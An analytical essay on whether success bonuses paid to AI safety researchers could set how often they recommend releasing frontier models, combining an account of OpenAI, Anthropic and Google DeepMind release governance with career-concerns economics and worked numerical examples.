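# Paying AI safety staff by deployment outcomes: can a success bonus set how often they recommend risky releases?

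## How AI releases are recommended and how safety staff are paid

A handful of companies train the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Before such a company offers a new model to the public, its own safety researchers test whether the model can, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They judge whether the company's precautions are good enough and advise for or against the release, but the executives decide. A bad release can hurt people, while a needless delay keeps a useful product from them and gives competitors time.

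Economists have studied advisers in roughly this position for decades, mostly managers and investment officers. Some conclude that advisers recommend too little risk when others judge them by their visible failures, and that an employer can correct this with a bonus paid only after a success. No published work appears to apply this idea to AI safety staff. Whether it applies to them depends first on how their advice reaches decision-makers and what they earn.

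### One release at OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published a good deal about who does what when it decides whether to release a model. Its model Astra is a useful example because it reached a higher level on the company's own danger scale than any earlier OpenAI model.

The scale comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers "severe harm", meaning events that would kill or badly injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, so that the scores come close to what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety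 Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials by outside experts.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, in which staff list the ways severe harm could occur, the precautions against each, the evidence that those precautions work, and the remaining risk.

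Astra went through this in the late summer of 2026. In August, the model was nearing the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company that writes its own standard can evidently revise it while a model is under review. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for its release, and models under the Astra name are now public.

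The 2025 framework gives the advisory group three options when it considers a release. The group can declare itself confident in the safeguards and recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that they work, or find them insufficient and recommend further safeguards or different conditions of release. Outright refusal is not an option, though demanding safeguards that nobody has yet built would have much the same effect. The group is also supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which mildly favours approval.

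Changing the conditions of a release can mean giving fewer people access. For example, OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers stronger cybersecurity abilities only to defenders the company has vetted, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the go or no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. Leadership can also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above both and can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Leadership appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms that leadership may renew, so those who advise against a release are advising the people who decide whether they stay.

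OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It sets a lower threshold for a serious incident, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and to write down why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. The document refers readers to the 2025 framework for who decides.

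OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. OpenAI reviews the safety of the model and its safeguards between stages. During research, the model stays in a sealed environment with no internet connection. Once staff start using it, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this step a large change in risk. Before staff use begins, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend and how easily people can monitor it. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outside testers for the most capable models, and takes a second look at any alarms that went off during staff use. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and OpenAI can halt training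 or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

An adviser at OpenAI can therefore recommend for or against releasing the same model more than once, and by the last recommendation the company has already seen how the model behaves when its own staff use it.

OpenAI would like the evidence at these points to take the form of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those engineers already write for aircraft and nuclear plants. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described them as an "aspirational north star". For now a good deal depends on judgement. If a safety case could settle the matter by itself, how the company paid the people who wrote it would hardly be important.

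The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had split the work among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. On either account, several people contribute to a recommendation, which the economic models simplify by assuming a single adviser.

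### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started with a simpler policy than its current one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version defined levels of capability, required protections for each, and promised that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, is organised around Risk Reports, the company's written arguments about how dangerous its models are, and includes provisions for outside review of them.

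The reports give probability judgements rather than a pass or fail verdict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its argument in numbered claims, with the odds expressed in words. One claim is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning a serious hidden tendency to act against the developers' intentions in all sorts of settings, is "very unlikely" in the models under review. A later claim is that if such a tendency did exist, the company would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. These judgements come from people who know the models well, and an outsider can do little to check whether "very unlikely" was an honest reading of the evidence or a slightly generous one. The report also covers the review carried out before Anthropic's own staff start using a model.

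In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that when capabilities advance a long way, the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each veto a release. The Trust is a body of independent trustees with a say in who sits on the board. Anthropic expanded the Trust's powers in April 2026, and it can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and approves the choice of reviewers. thezvi complains that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, which leaves outsiders relying on the company's good intentions.

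Leadership can also decide on its own to delay. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. No incident had prompted the training delay.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has been less specific about who decides. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches a "critical capability level", and a corporate governance body has to find that case adequate. The framework does not name a single executive who makes the decision, and the public text does not show how a researcher's doubts would reach the governance body.

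Written procedures of this sort are now common. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed internal and external oversight and conditions for halting development among the elements they share. The quality of these procedures varies a lot. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first on risk assessment, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

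### What safety staff earn

Less is public about how safety staff are paid. AI companies generally pay their researchers a salary plus equity (shares or something close to shares), and they seem to pay safety researchers the same way. When OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, it offered $555,000 a year plus equity. That is a senior post, so its pay is a poor guide to what a junior evaluator earns. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how much equity its safety researchers hold or how managers score their work.

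Equity usually vests, which means that employees come to own it in instalments over several years and lose the rest if they leave early. If the company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, staff must also wait for the company to arrange a sale before they can turn their shares into money. In one such sale, in October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. A stock-market listing would make selling much easier, and the Financial Times account of the Preparedness team described the change as streamlining before a listing. Google DeepMind's researchers do not have to wait for a company-arranged sale, because shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, already trade every day.

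Equity can also affect what safety staff feel free to say. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had used its exit papers to threaten departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after the report and said it had never carried it out.

None of this pay depends on whether a particular release went well, except through the release's effect on the value of the whole company. No public evidence shows that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind ties the pay of safety staff or executives to safety results or deployment outcomes. OpenAI's two frameworks cover reports, roles and terms of appointment, but not pay. The closest example is Microsoft, which announced in May 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress against the company's security plans.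 That scheme covers top executives and cybersecurity in general, so it differs considerably from a bonus for the researcher who advised on a model.

### The engineer's signature

The economic idea is easier to see in a more ordinary job. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) mentions an engineer who must decide whether to certify a technology that nobody has run at scale. The technology might be a new valve for a chemical plant. After studying the drawings and test results, the engineer privately estimates the probability that the valve will hold up in service, perhaps 85 percent. This probability is the engineer's **confidence**, *p*. The employer can't see *p*, only whether the engineer certifies the valve and, later, whether it works or bursts.

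There is some lowest confidence at which the engineer will still sign. That is the **cutoff**, *c*. Suppose a hundred designs arrive over the years and the engineer's confidence in them spreads evenly between 50 and 100 percent. With a cutoff of 90 percent the engineer signs twenty of them; with a cutoff of 80 percent, forty. The share that gets a signature is the **recommendation rate**, *q*, and in general

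*q* = Pr(*p* ≥ *c*),

the probability that confidence is at or above the cutoff. The valves are the same in both cases. Only the engineer's willingness to sign has changed.

The cutoff depends partly on the damage a burst valve would do, which any decent engineer cares about, and partly on the engineer's reputation. If a certified valve bursts, colleagues and future employers can find out who signed for it, but if the engineer rejects a good valve, it never goes into service and nobody learns that it would have worked. Economists use the term **career concerns** for how people's behaviour changes when they know others judge their ability from visible results.

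The employer might try to use pay to get more signatures. It can promise a bonus for some outcomes, but it cannot fine the engineer when a valve bursts. This restriction is called **limited liability** (the term is better known in company law, where it protects shareholders). Lukyanov and colleagues build it into their model by allowing payments only on top of a fixed salary.

The employer can now offer a **success bonus**, *b*, which it pays only if the engineer signed, the valve went into service and the valve worked. The offer is worth *p* × *b* on average to an engineer with confidence *p*, so a $10,000 bonus is worth $8,000 for a design at 80 percent and nothing for a design left unsigned. If the bonus is large enough, the engineer will sign designs that used to fall just short. If the employer knows how reluctant the engineer is, it can in principle pick the bonus that lowers the cutoff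 from 90 percent to 80, which raises the signatures from twenty in a hundred to forty.

At an AI company, the safety researcher takes the engineer's place as the **adviser**, and the executives or board members who receive the advice and decide are the **leadership**. Recommending the release is **risky advice**, and recommending delay, restrictions or no release is **safe advice**. The comparison is imperfect because Lukyanov and colleagues assume an employer that has bound itself to carry out risky advice, while leadership at an AI company keeps the right to refuse. It is also much harder to tell whether an AI model's release went well than whether a valve has burst. The question is still whether the size of the success bonus, *b*, in an employment contract could set how often safety researchers recommend release.

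## Why fear for one's reputation raises the bar for recommending risk

An engineer's reputation suffers when a valve they certified bursts and improves when one works, so an engineer who wanted to impress people might certify more valves. Whether concern for reputation makes the engineer more cautious depends on what other people can learn from a success and from a failure.

### An adviser of unknown ability

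In the model that Lukyanov and colleagues use, each adviser has either high or low ability, meaning skill at telling projects that will go well from projects that won't. Nobody knows which kind an adviser is, and that includes the adviser. The colleagues and future employers whose opinion matters for the adviser's career start with some probability that the adviser has high ability. This probability is the adviser's **reputation**. (The model lumps all these observers into one audience, although AI researchers have several.)

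The adviser studies a proposed release and receives a private signal between 0 and 1. A higher signal is better news, by an amount that depends on the adviser's precision, which in the paper's numerical example is 0.8 for high ability and 0.2 for low ability. In effect, a low-ability adviser has a one-in-four chance of seeing what a high-ability adviser would have seen, and otherwise sees random noise.

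In the example, half of all advisers have high ability and half of all releases would go well. The average precision is therefore 0.5. Advisers don't know their own precision, so they all use the average to turn the signal into confidence:

*p* = 0.25 + 0.5 × signal.

The best possible signal leaves an adviser 75 percent confident, and the worst leaves 25 percent.

The adviser then recommends for the release (risky advice) or against it (safe advice). After risky advice, the release goes ahead and everyone sees whether it went well, but safe advice leaves no outcome to observe. Observers never learn the adviser's signal, and they revise the adviser's reputation by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

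An adviser in this position recommends the risky option only when their confidence in its success is above a cutoff. As long as a success is worth more to the adviser than a failure, risky advice becomes more attractive as confidence rises, while the value of safe advice stays the same. The two values can therefore be equal at only one level of confidence, which is the cutoff. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, prove this for any continuous signal in which higher values are better news, taking as given how success and failure affect the adviser's reputation.

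### What a success and a failure reveal

Suppose advisers recommend release whenever the signal is at least 0.5, which corresponds to 50 percent confidence. Out of 400 cases, with 200 advisers of each ability and equal numbers of good and bad releases, the formulas of Lukyanov and colleagues give these results:

| What observers see | High-ability advisers | Low-ability advisers | Share with high ability |
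|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, went well | 70 | 55 | 56% |
| Recommended, went badly | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| Advised against | 100 | 100 | 50% |

A success lifts the adviser's reputation from 0.50 to 0.56, and a failure cuts it to 0.40. Safe advice leaves it at 0.50, because both kinds of adviser give safe advice equally often.

A failure lowers an adviser's reputation more (0.10) than a success raises it (0.06), but successes are common enough that the gains and losses cancel exactly. Of the 200 recommended releases, 125 (62.5 percent) go well, so the average reputation after a recommendation is 0.625 × 0.56 + 0.375 × 0.40 = 0.50, the same as before. The gains and losses must cancel because if observers could predict that recommending would on average lower an adviser's reputation, they should already have lowered it.

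An adviser at the margin, with 50 percent confidence, can expect a reputation of 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.48 after giving risky advice, which is 0.02 less than after giving safe advice. Observers know that the adviser recommended the release but not how confident the adviser was, so they assume the average confidence of everyone who recommends, 62.5 percent. Advisers whose confidence is between 50 and 62.5 percent therefore expect to lose reputation by recommending, while those with higher confidence expect to gain.

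In general, if *r* is the adviser's reputation beforehand, *r*₊ after a success and *r*₋ after a failure, the marginal adviser's expected loss is

*K* = *r* − [*c* × *r*₊ + (1 − *c*) × *r*₋].

Lukyanov and colleagues show that *K* is positive at every cutoff except the two extremes, where advisers always or never recommend.

The caution comes from advisers knowing privately that a case is weaker than the ones people usually recommend. It doesn't depend on advisers disliking risk. The model values reputation linearly, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.50 is worth as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.60. The fact that rejected projects leave no trace is not enough by itself to make advisers cautious. Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, analyses a model in which safe choices reveal nothing, good and bad outcomes are equally visible, and the expert's expected payoff depends on the same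 odds of success that the public uses. When reputation is valued linearly in that model, career concerns produce no caution.

### How far the caution goes

The advisers in the example also care how the release turns out. They gain 0.4 from a success and lose 0.4 from a failure, on a scale where a reputation for certainly high ability is worth 1 more than a reputation for certainly low ability. If reputation didn't matter to them, they would recommend the release whenever they were at least 50 percent confident of success, as the employer wants. Career concerns raise that cutoff to about 52.5 percent, which lowers the recommendation rate from 50 cases in a hundred to 45.

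The extra expected payoff that the marginal adviser needs before giving risky advice is the **encouragement deficit**, *D*. It equals the expected reputational loss minus whatever the adviser expects to gain from the outcome itself:

*D* = *K* − [*c* × 0.4 − (1 − *c*) × 0.4].

At 50 percent confidence the bracket is zero, so *D* is 0.02. At 52.5 percent the adviser's stake in the outcome exactly offsets the reputational loss and *D* is zero, so this is the cutoff when there is no bonus.

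A shift of two and a half points is modest, but its size depends heavily on that stake. Lukyanov and colleagues don't vary the stake in their example, but their formulas allow it. With half the stake, the cutoff settles near 55 percent and the recommendation rate drops to about 40 in a hundred. With no stake, the cutoff keeps rising. If observers expect a cutoff of 50 percent, advisers want to recommend only above 62.5 percent. Once observers expect 62.5 percent, the average confidence behind a recommendation rises to about 69 percent, and advisers want to recommend only above that. Each round halves the remaining distance to 75 percent, the highest confidence anyone can have, and in the end nobody recommends anything.

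Bengt Holmström, an economist at MIT, found this unravelling in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, a paper he wrote in 1982 and published in a journal much later (Holmstrom 1999). Companies complained that their managers, especially the younger ones, avoided risk, even though a manager on a fixed salary should have no reason to avoid it. He argued that investments test a manager's talent, and the result affects what the manager can earn later.

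He first supposed that managers could prove to their superiors how good a project's chances were. A risk-neutral manager then has no reason to hide a good project, since the possible gains and losses in reputation balance, but a risk-averse manager would rather claim there was nothing worth investing in. Risk-averse managers particularly dislike projects that would test their talent well, and prefer ones that could easily fail for reasons outside the manager's control.

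Holmstrom then assumed that only the manager knows a project's odds. Talented managers succeed with a probability that varies from project to project, and untalented ones succeed half the time. The company wants managers to invest whenever a talented manager's odds are at least even. Suppose half of all managers are talented and observers expect them to follow that rule. By his formulas, a success raises the estimate of a manager's talent from 0.50 to 0.60, and a failure lowers it to 0.33. A manager with an even-odds project expects an estimate of about 0.47 if he invests, which is below 0.50, so he declines. Because these managers care only about future wages, the same problem recurs at any higher cutoff observers might expect, and the only equilibrium has no investment. Holmstrom compared this to the used-car market in George Akerlof's "lemons" model, where good cars leave the market because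 buyers can't judge quality.

The two cases differ in whether anyone else can check the odds. An adviser who can put the whole argument for a recommendation on paper, so that others see how strong it was, has much less to fear from an honest failure. Safety cases and risk reports do some of this for AI releases, but much of the adviser's confidence remains private.

Holmstrom suggested that a stock option might help, because it gives the manager a share of the gains without the losses, but he left that for later work. A success bonus similarly rewards staff when a release goes well without penalizing them when it goes badly.

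### Whether a better reputation brings more caution

People often say that senior experts play it safe because they have more to lose. Lukyanov and Vlasova turn this into a theorem. In their model, leadership always follows safe advice and follows risky advice with a probability that rises with the adviser's reputation. Without a bonus, and with reputation as the adviser's only concern, the cutoff is

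*c* = loss from failure / (gain from success + loss from failure).

With the numbers above, that is 0.10 / 0.16, or 62.5 percent. For the cutoff to rise with reputation, the loss from a failure has to grow fast enough compared with the gain from a success. Lukyanov and Vlasova call this **relative diagnosticity**. For a small increase in reputation, it requires

*c* × (increase in the gain) ≤ (1 − *c*) × (increase in the loss).

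Part of their explanation is that leadership acts more often on the advice of respected experts, which makes those experts' failures more visible. But their proof doesn't use this and depends only on relative diagnosticity. The chance that leadership follows the advice multiplies the gain and the loss equally, so it drops out of the cutoff.

That condition is hard to defend as a general rule. When observers are already certain that an adviser's ability is high or low, one failure doesn't change their opinion. The reputational loss from a failure is therefore zero at both ends of the scale, so it cannot keep growing with reputation across the whole range. Lukyanov and Vlasova also derive the condition from normally distributed signals, but their derivation contains a sign error. It implies that the higher an adviser's reputation is before a failure, the lower it is afterwards. Under Bayes'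 rule, if two advisers have the same failure, the one with the better reputation beforehand still has the better reputation afterwards.

The formulas of Lukyanov and colleagues allow a direct check, although their own example uses only a reputation of 0.50. Keeping the two precisions and the even-odds cutoff, and changing only the starting reputation, gives:

| Reputation before | After a success | After a failure | Expected loss of the marginal adviser |
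|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.022 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.012 |

The loss is largest at a reputation of about 0.64 and shrinks above that. An adviser in whom observers have 90 percent confidence stands to lose about as much as one in whom they have 30 percent confidence. On these numbers, the most cautious advisers are those with a promising but unproven record.

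Lukyanov and Vlasova themselves give a counterexample in which the relation reverses. It assumes that the gain from a success grows quickly with reputation while the loss from a failure hardly changes. Suppose an adviser always loses 0.10 from a failure, but gains 0.07 from a success at a reputation of 0.2 and 0.13 at a reputation of 0.8. The cutoff then falls from 59 percent to 43 percent as the adviser's reputation improves.

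Scientific retractions offer some evidence on how the penalty for failure varies with a person's standing. In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015) compared scientists who had to retract an article with similar scientists who had not. Citations to the retracted scientists' earlier, sound articles fell by 10 percent on average (2017 journal version), so readers revised their view of the scientist as well as of the article. Eminent scientists suffered a larger penalty than others after fraud or misconduct, but Azoulay and colleagues found no evidence of a difference after honest mistakes. A release that goes badly after careful advice is closer to an honest mistake than to fraud, so the study gives little support to the idea that such a failure hurts eminent people more.

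### Advisers who know how good they are

So far we have assumed that nobody, including the adviser, knows the adviser's ability. Chen (*Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking*, 2015) drops that assumption and gets the opposite result.

One of Chen's examples is a doctor choosing between drugs with known effects and riskier surgery. A skilled surgeon is more likely to succeed when operating, and so has reason to operate more often. Patients and colleagues who understand this will take a preference for drugs as a sign of low skill. Less skilled surgeons know this too, so they operate to avoid looking unskilled. Chen shows that when able people's chances of success are better in a suitably strong sense, choosing the risky option gives an agent a higher reputation than choosing the safe one, *even if the risky option fails*. Agents therefore always take too much risk, whether or not they dislike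 uncertainty about their reputation.

When agents can prove how good a project is, they make the right choices if they don't know their own ability, much as in Holmstrom's first case, but still take too much risk if they do. Chen suggests that people learn their ability partly by watching their own results. Holmstrom had already noted that an undervalued manager might take risks to prove himself.

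The surgeon's skill in Chen's model, however, makes the operation more likely to succeed, while an adviser's skill only improves the forecast. A safety researcher is somewhat like the surgeon when building safeguards, but not when only evaluating a finished AI model.

Concern for reputation can push a pure evaluator toward either boldness or caution. In a variation on the earlier example, advisers know their own precision, and confidence runs from 10 to 90 percent for high-ability advisers and from 40 to 60 percent for low-ability ones. If the bar for recommending is 60 percent, high-ability advisers clear it in 37.5 cases out of a hundred and low-ability advisers almost never do. Recommending a release is then a mark of skill, which gives weaker advisers a reason to be too bold. If the bar is 40 percent, low-ability advisers recommend everything, while high-ability advisers turn down 37.5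 cases in a hundred, so refusals impress people instead. Neither Chen nor Lukyanov and colleagues consider this case, but it suggests that the pressure on advisers who know their own skill depends on whether an ordinary release, judged without any special insight, would clear the bar.

### Who is bolder, juniors or seniors?

Most of the evidence comes from finance, where researchers can see what people recommended and what happened to their careers. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 managers who each ran a US stock fund alone at some point from 1992 to 1994. They counted a manager as "terminated" if the manager lost the fund and then disappeared from the industry or managed less money. That happened in 15.5 percent of the 1,320 yearly observations.

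A return ten percentage points below average raised the chance of termination by about 7 points for a manager of average age, about 44, and by 14 points for a manager ten years younger. For young managers, poor results greatly increased the risk of losing their jobs, but excellent results made them hardly any safer than decent ones. That gives a young manager a reason to avoid risk even without the mechanism of private confidence. Younger managers did hold more conventional portfolios and take less of the risk that comes from departing from the market.

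Chevalier and Ellison consider this consistent with fund companies learning about managers' ability over time, since one bad year is weaker evidence about a manager with a long record. They acknowledge that older managers may instead have become entrenched. They had no data on bonus contracts, which could also affect risk-taking.

Security analysts, who forecast company earnings for investors, show a similar pattern. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, at equal accuracy, over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, likewise found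 that boldness increased with experience, past accuracy and the size of the analyst's firm. Bold forecasts were also more accurate on average, as one would expect if analysts depart from the consensus only when they have good private reasons.

Seniors in these professions are therefore bolder than juniors, contrary to Lukyanov and Vlasova's theorem. The result fits better with the table of reputations above, if observers are still unsure about a typical junior and a typical senior has survived long enough for them to be fairly confident.

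Juniors can also be bold. In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang treated analysts as competitors for places on an annual "All-star" list and for rewards within their own firms. Using data from 1991 to 2007, they found that analysts who were behind partway through the contest were more likely than those ahead to make bolder forecasts in the remaining time. The effect was stronger among inexperienced analysts and near the end of the contest. Someone who is behind has less reputation to protect and may need a surprising success to catch up.

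An analyst's bold forecast also differs somewhat from risky advice. The company eventually reports its earnings, which tests cautious and bold forecasts alike, but nobody finds out how a rejected release would have gone. Analysts are also bold when they disagree with other analysts in either direction. At an AI company where everyone else wants to release a model, the researcher who argues for delay departs from the consensus. If managers treat such researchers as brokerages treat bold young analysts, fear for their careers could push junior safety researchers towards recommending the release.

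## What the success-bonus result proves and where it overstates

Lukyanov and Vlasova give a formula for a success bonus that should overcome advisers' fear for their reputations and produce whatever recommendation rate leadership chooses. The algebra is right, but the formula works for fewer rates than they claim. They also treat the adviser's reputational gains and losses as fixed, although a bonus can change them.

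### From the cutoff to the bonus

Safe advice leaves the adviser's reputation where it was, so we can count gains and losses from there. Let *S* be the career gain when a recommended release goes well and *F* the career loss when it goes badly, both in the same units as pay. An adviser with confidence *p* who recommends the release can expect

*p* × (*S* + *b*) − (1 − *p*) × *F*.

The adviser recommends the release if this is above zero. For the marginal adviser it is exactly zero, and solving for *p* gives the cutoff:

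*c* = *F* / (*S* + *b* + *F*).

Suppose *S* is 1 and *F* is 4, where one unit might be $100,000 of future earnings. With no bonus, the cutoff is 4/5, or 80 percent. A bonus of 3 lowers it to 4/8, or 50 percent. If the adviser's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across cases, the bonus raises the recommendation rate from 20 to 50 percent.

Leadership would use the formula in the other direction. It picks a rate, works out which cutoff produces that rate, and solves for the bonus:

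*b* = *F*/*c* − *S* − *F*.

With confidence spread evenly, the cutoff for a target rate *q* is simply 1 − *q*:

| Target rate | Cutoff | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | −0.56 |
| 20% | 80% | 0 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 50% | 3 |
| 80% | 20% | 15 |
| 90% | 10% | 35 |

The bonus rises steeply because the marginal adviser becomes less likely to collect it. An adviser who sees a 20 percent chance that a release will go well would need a bonus of 15 to recommend it, and that bonus would be worth only 3 to them on average.

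The bonus can also be calculated from the encouragement deficit, *D*. For an adviser who cares only about reputation and pay, *D* at the cutoff is (1 − *c*) × *F* − *c* × *S*. The marginal adviser receives the bonus with probability *c*, so it must be *D*/*c*. At a cutoff of 50 percent, the deficit is 1.5 and the bonus is 3, as before.

Without a bonus, only the ratio of *F* to *S* affects the cutoff, so doubling both leaves it at 80 percent. A bonus makes their size matter too. If *S* is 2 and *F* is 8, a bonus of 3 lowers the cutoff only to 62 percent, and the adviser recommends 38 releases in a hundred instead of the 50 leadership had planned on. A fixed bonus therefore has less effect when reputations become more valuable, for instance because rival companies start bidding for well-regarded researchers.

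Leadership at an AI company can also refuse a recommended release. As before, the chance of refusal doesn't change the cutoff, because a refused release earns no bonus. Lukyanov and Vlasova conclude that leadership can separately control how often advisers recommend a release, through the bonus, and how many recommended releases happen, through refusals. If advisers recommend a release in 50 percent of cases and leadership accepts four in five recommendations, releases happen in 40 percent of cases.

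In a second version of the paper, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper from February 2026, Lukyanov and Vlasova conclude instead that frequent refusals make advisers more cautious, and they give a different formula for the bonus. The results differ because the Toulouse version omits a term for the adviser's existing reputation when leadership refuses a release, so the adviser gets nothing. Suppose that reputation is worth 5 and leadership accepts four recommendations in five. To reach a cutoff of 50 percent, the Toulouse formula requires a bonus of 5.5 and the other formula a bonus of 3. If refusals don't harm reputations, a bonus of 5.5 would lower the cutoff to 38 percent, so leadership would pay more and get bolder advice than it wanted.

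### Rates that a success bonus cannot reach

A recommendation rate of 10 percent would require the adviser in the example to pay 0.56 after every success, which limited liability rules out. A success bonus can therefore raise the recommendation rate above its level without a bonus, but cannot lower it. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption about the liability of product teams, whom a company can charge only up to a fixed limit for a harmful launch.

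The papers are inconsistent about which experimentation rates a success bonus can produce. In one version of *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov and Vlasova state that every rate strictly between 0 and 1 has its own bonus, even though their model assumes that the bonus is never negative. They also claim "any target experimentation rate" in the abstract of the Toulouse version, but the proposition they prove there covers only rates above the one that advisers choose with no bonus. Lukyanov and colleagues formally state the result for the same narrower range in *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias*, the September 2025 draft of what became *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*. To reach the lower rates, they added penalties for failure.

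In the example, a penalty of 5 for a failed release would raise the cutoff to (4 + 5) / (1 + 4 + 5), or 90 percent. On the scale used above, that penalty would take $500,000 from a researcher whose honest advice turned out badly. Few people would sign such a contract, and many who did could not pay.

Leadership could get the same rate without taking anything away from staff by paying them 0.5 for each recommendation against release, which also raises the cutoff to 90 percent. Lukyanov and colleagues mention that such a payment is necessary when advisers need restraining. It respects limited liability, but leadership would pay it in nine cases out of ten, whether or not there was good reason to hold the model back.

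The best success bonus is zero unless safety researchers would recommend too few releases without one.

### A table in which the bonus falls

Even for higher rates, the result has a problem, and it shows up in the September 2025 draft. Lukyanov and colleagues state there that a larger bonus raises the recommendation rate. But they also calculated the bonus for five target rates, and the numbers go the other way:

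| Target rate | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the marginal adviser | 72% | 61% | 50% | 39% | 28% |
| Bonus per success | 0.160 | 0.101 | 0.022 | −0.117 | −0.423 |

Someone who took this table at face value would pay advisers to recommend fewer releases and fine them to get more.

The published bonuses don't contain an arithmetic error. They can be reproduced from the assumptions below if observers expect both kinds of adviser to use the same signal cutoff. Half the advisers in the example have high ability, and half of the releases would go well. Each adviser sees a signal that follows a bell curve, centred on 1 for a good release and 0 for a bad one. Low-ability advisers' signals are more scattered, with a standard deviation of 1.7 rather than 1. The value of a reputation is its square, so a reputation of 0.50 is worth 0.25. The target rate and the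 marginal confidence are those of a high-ability adviser.

For a target of 20 percent, that cutoff is a signal of 1.45. High-ability advisers see a signal at least that strong for 33 percent of good releases and 7 percent of bad ones. For low-ability advisers, the figures are 40 and 20 percent, because their signals are more scattered and exceed a high cutoff more often. By Bayes' rule, an adviser's reputation falls from 0.50 to 0.45 even after a success, falls to 0.27 after a failure, and rises to 0.53 after safe advice.

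After squaring, these are worth 0.204, 0.074 and 0.283. The marginal adviser is 72.1 percent confident and expects 0.721 × 0.204 + 0.279 × 0.074 = 0.168 from recommending, which is 0.115 less than the 0.283 from safe advice. The adviser collects the bonus 72.1 percent of the time, so the bonus must be 0.115 / 0.721, or 0.160, to make up the difference.

For a target of 80 percent, the signal cutoff drops to −0.45. High-ability advisers now recommend 93 percent of good releases and 67 percent of bad ones, and low-ability advisers recommend 80 and 60 percent. Reputation is 0.54 after a success, 0.53 after a failure and 0.40 after safe advice. For the marginal adviser, who is 27.9 percent confident of success, recommending is worth 0.280 on average and safe advice is worth 0.162. The adviser therefore prefers to recommend by 0.118, and leadership would have to deduct 0.118 / 0.279, or 0.423,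 after each success to cancel that preference. The other three columns show the same pattern.

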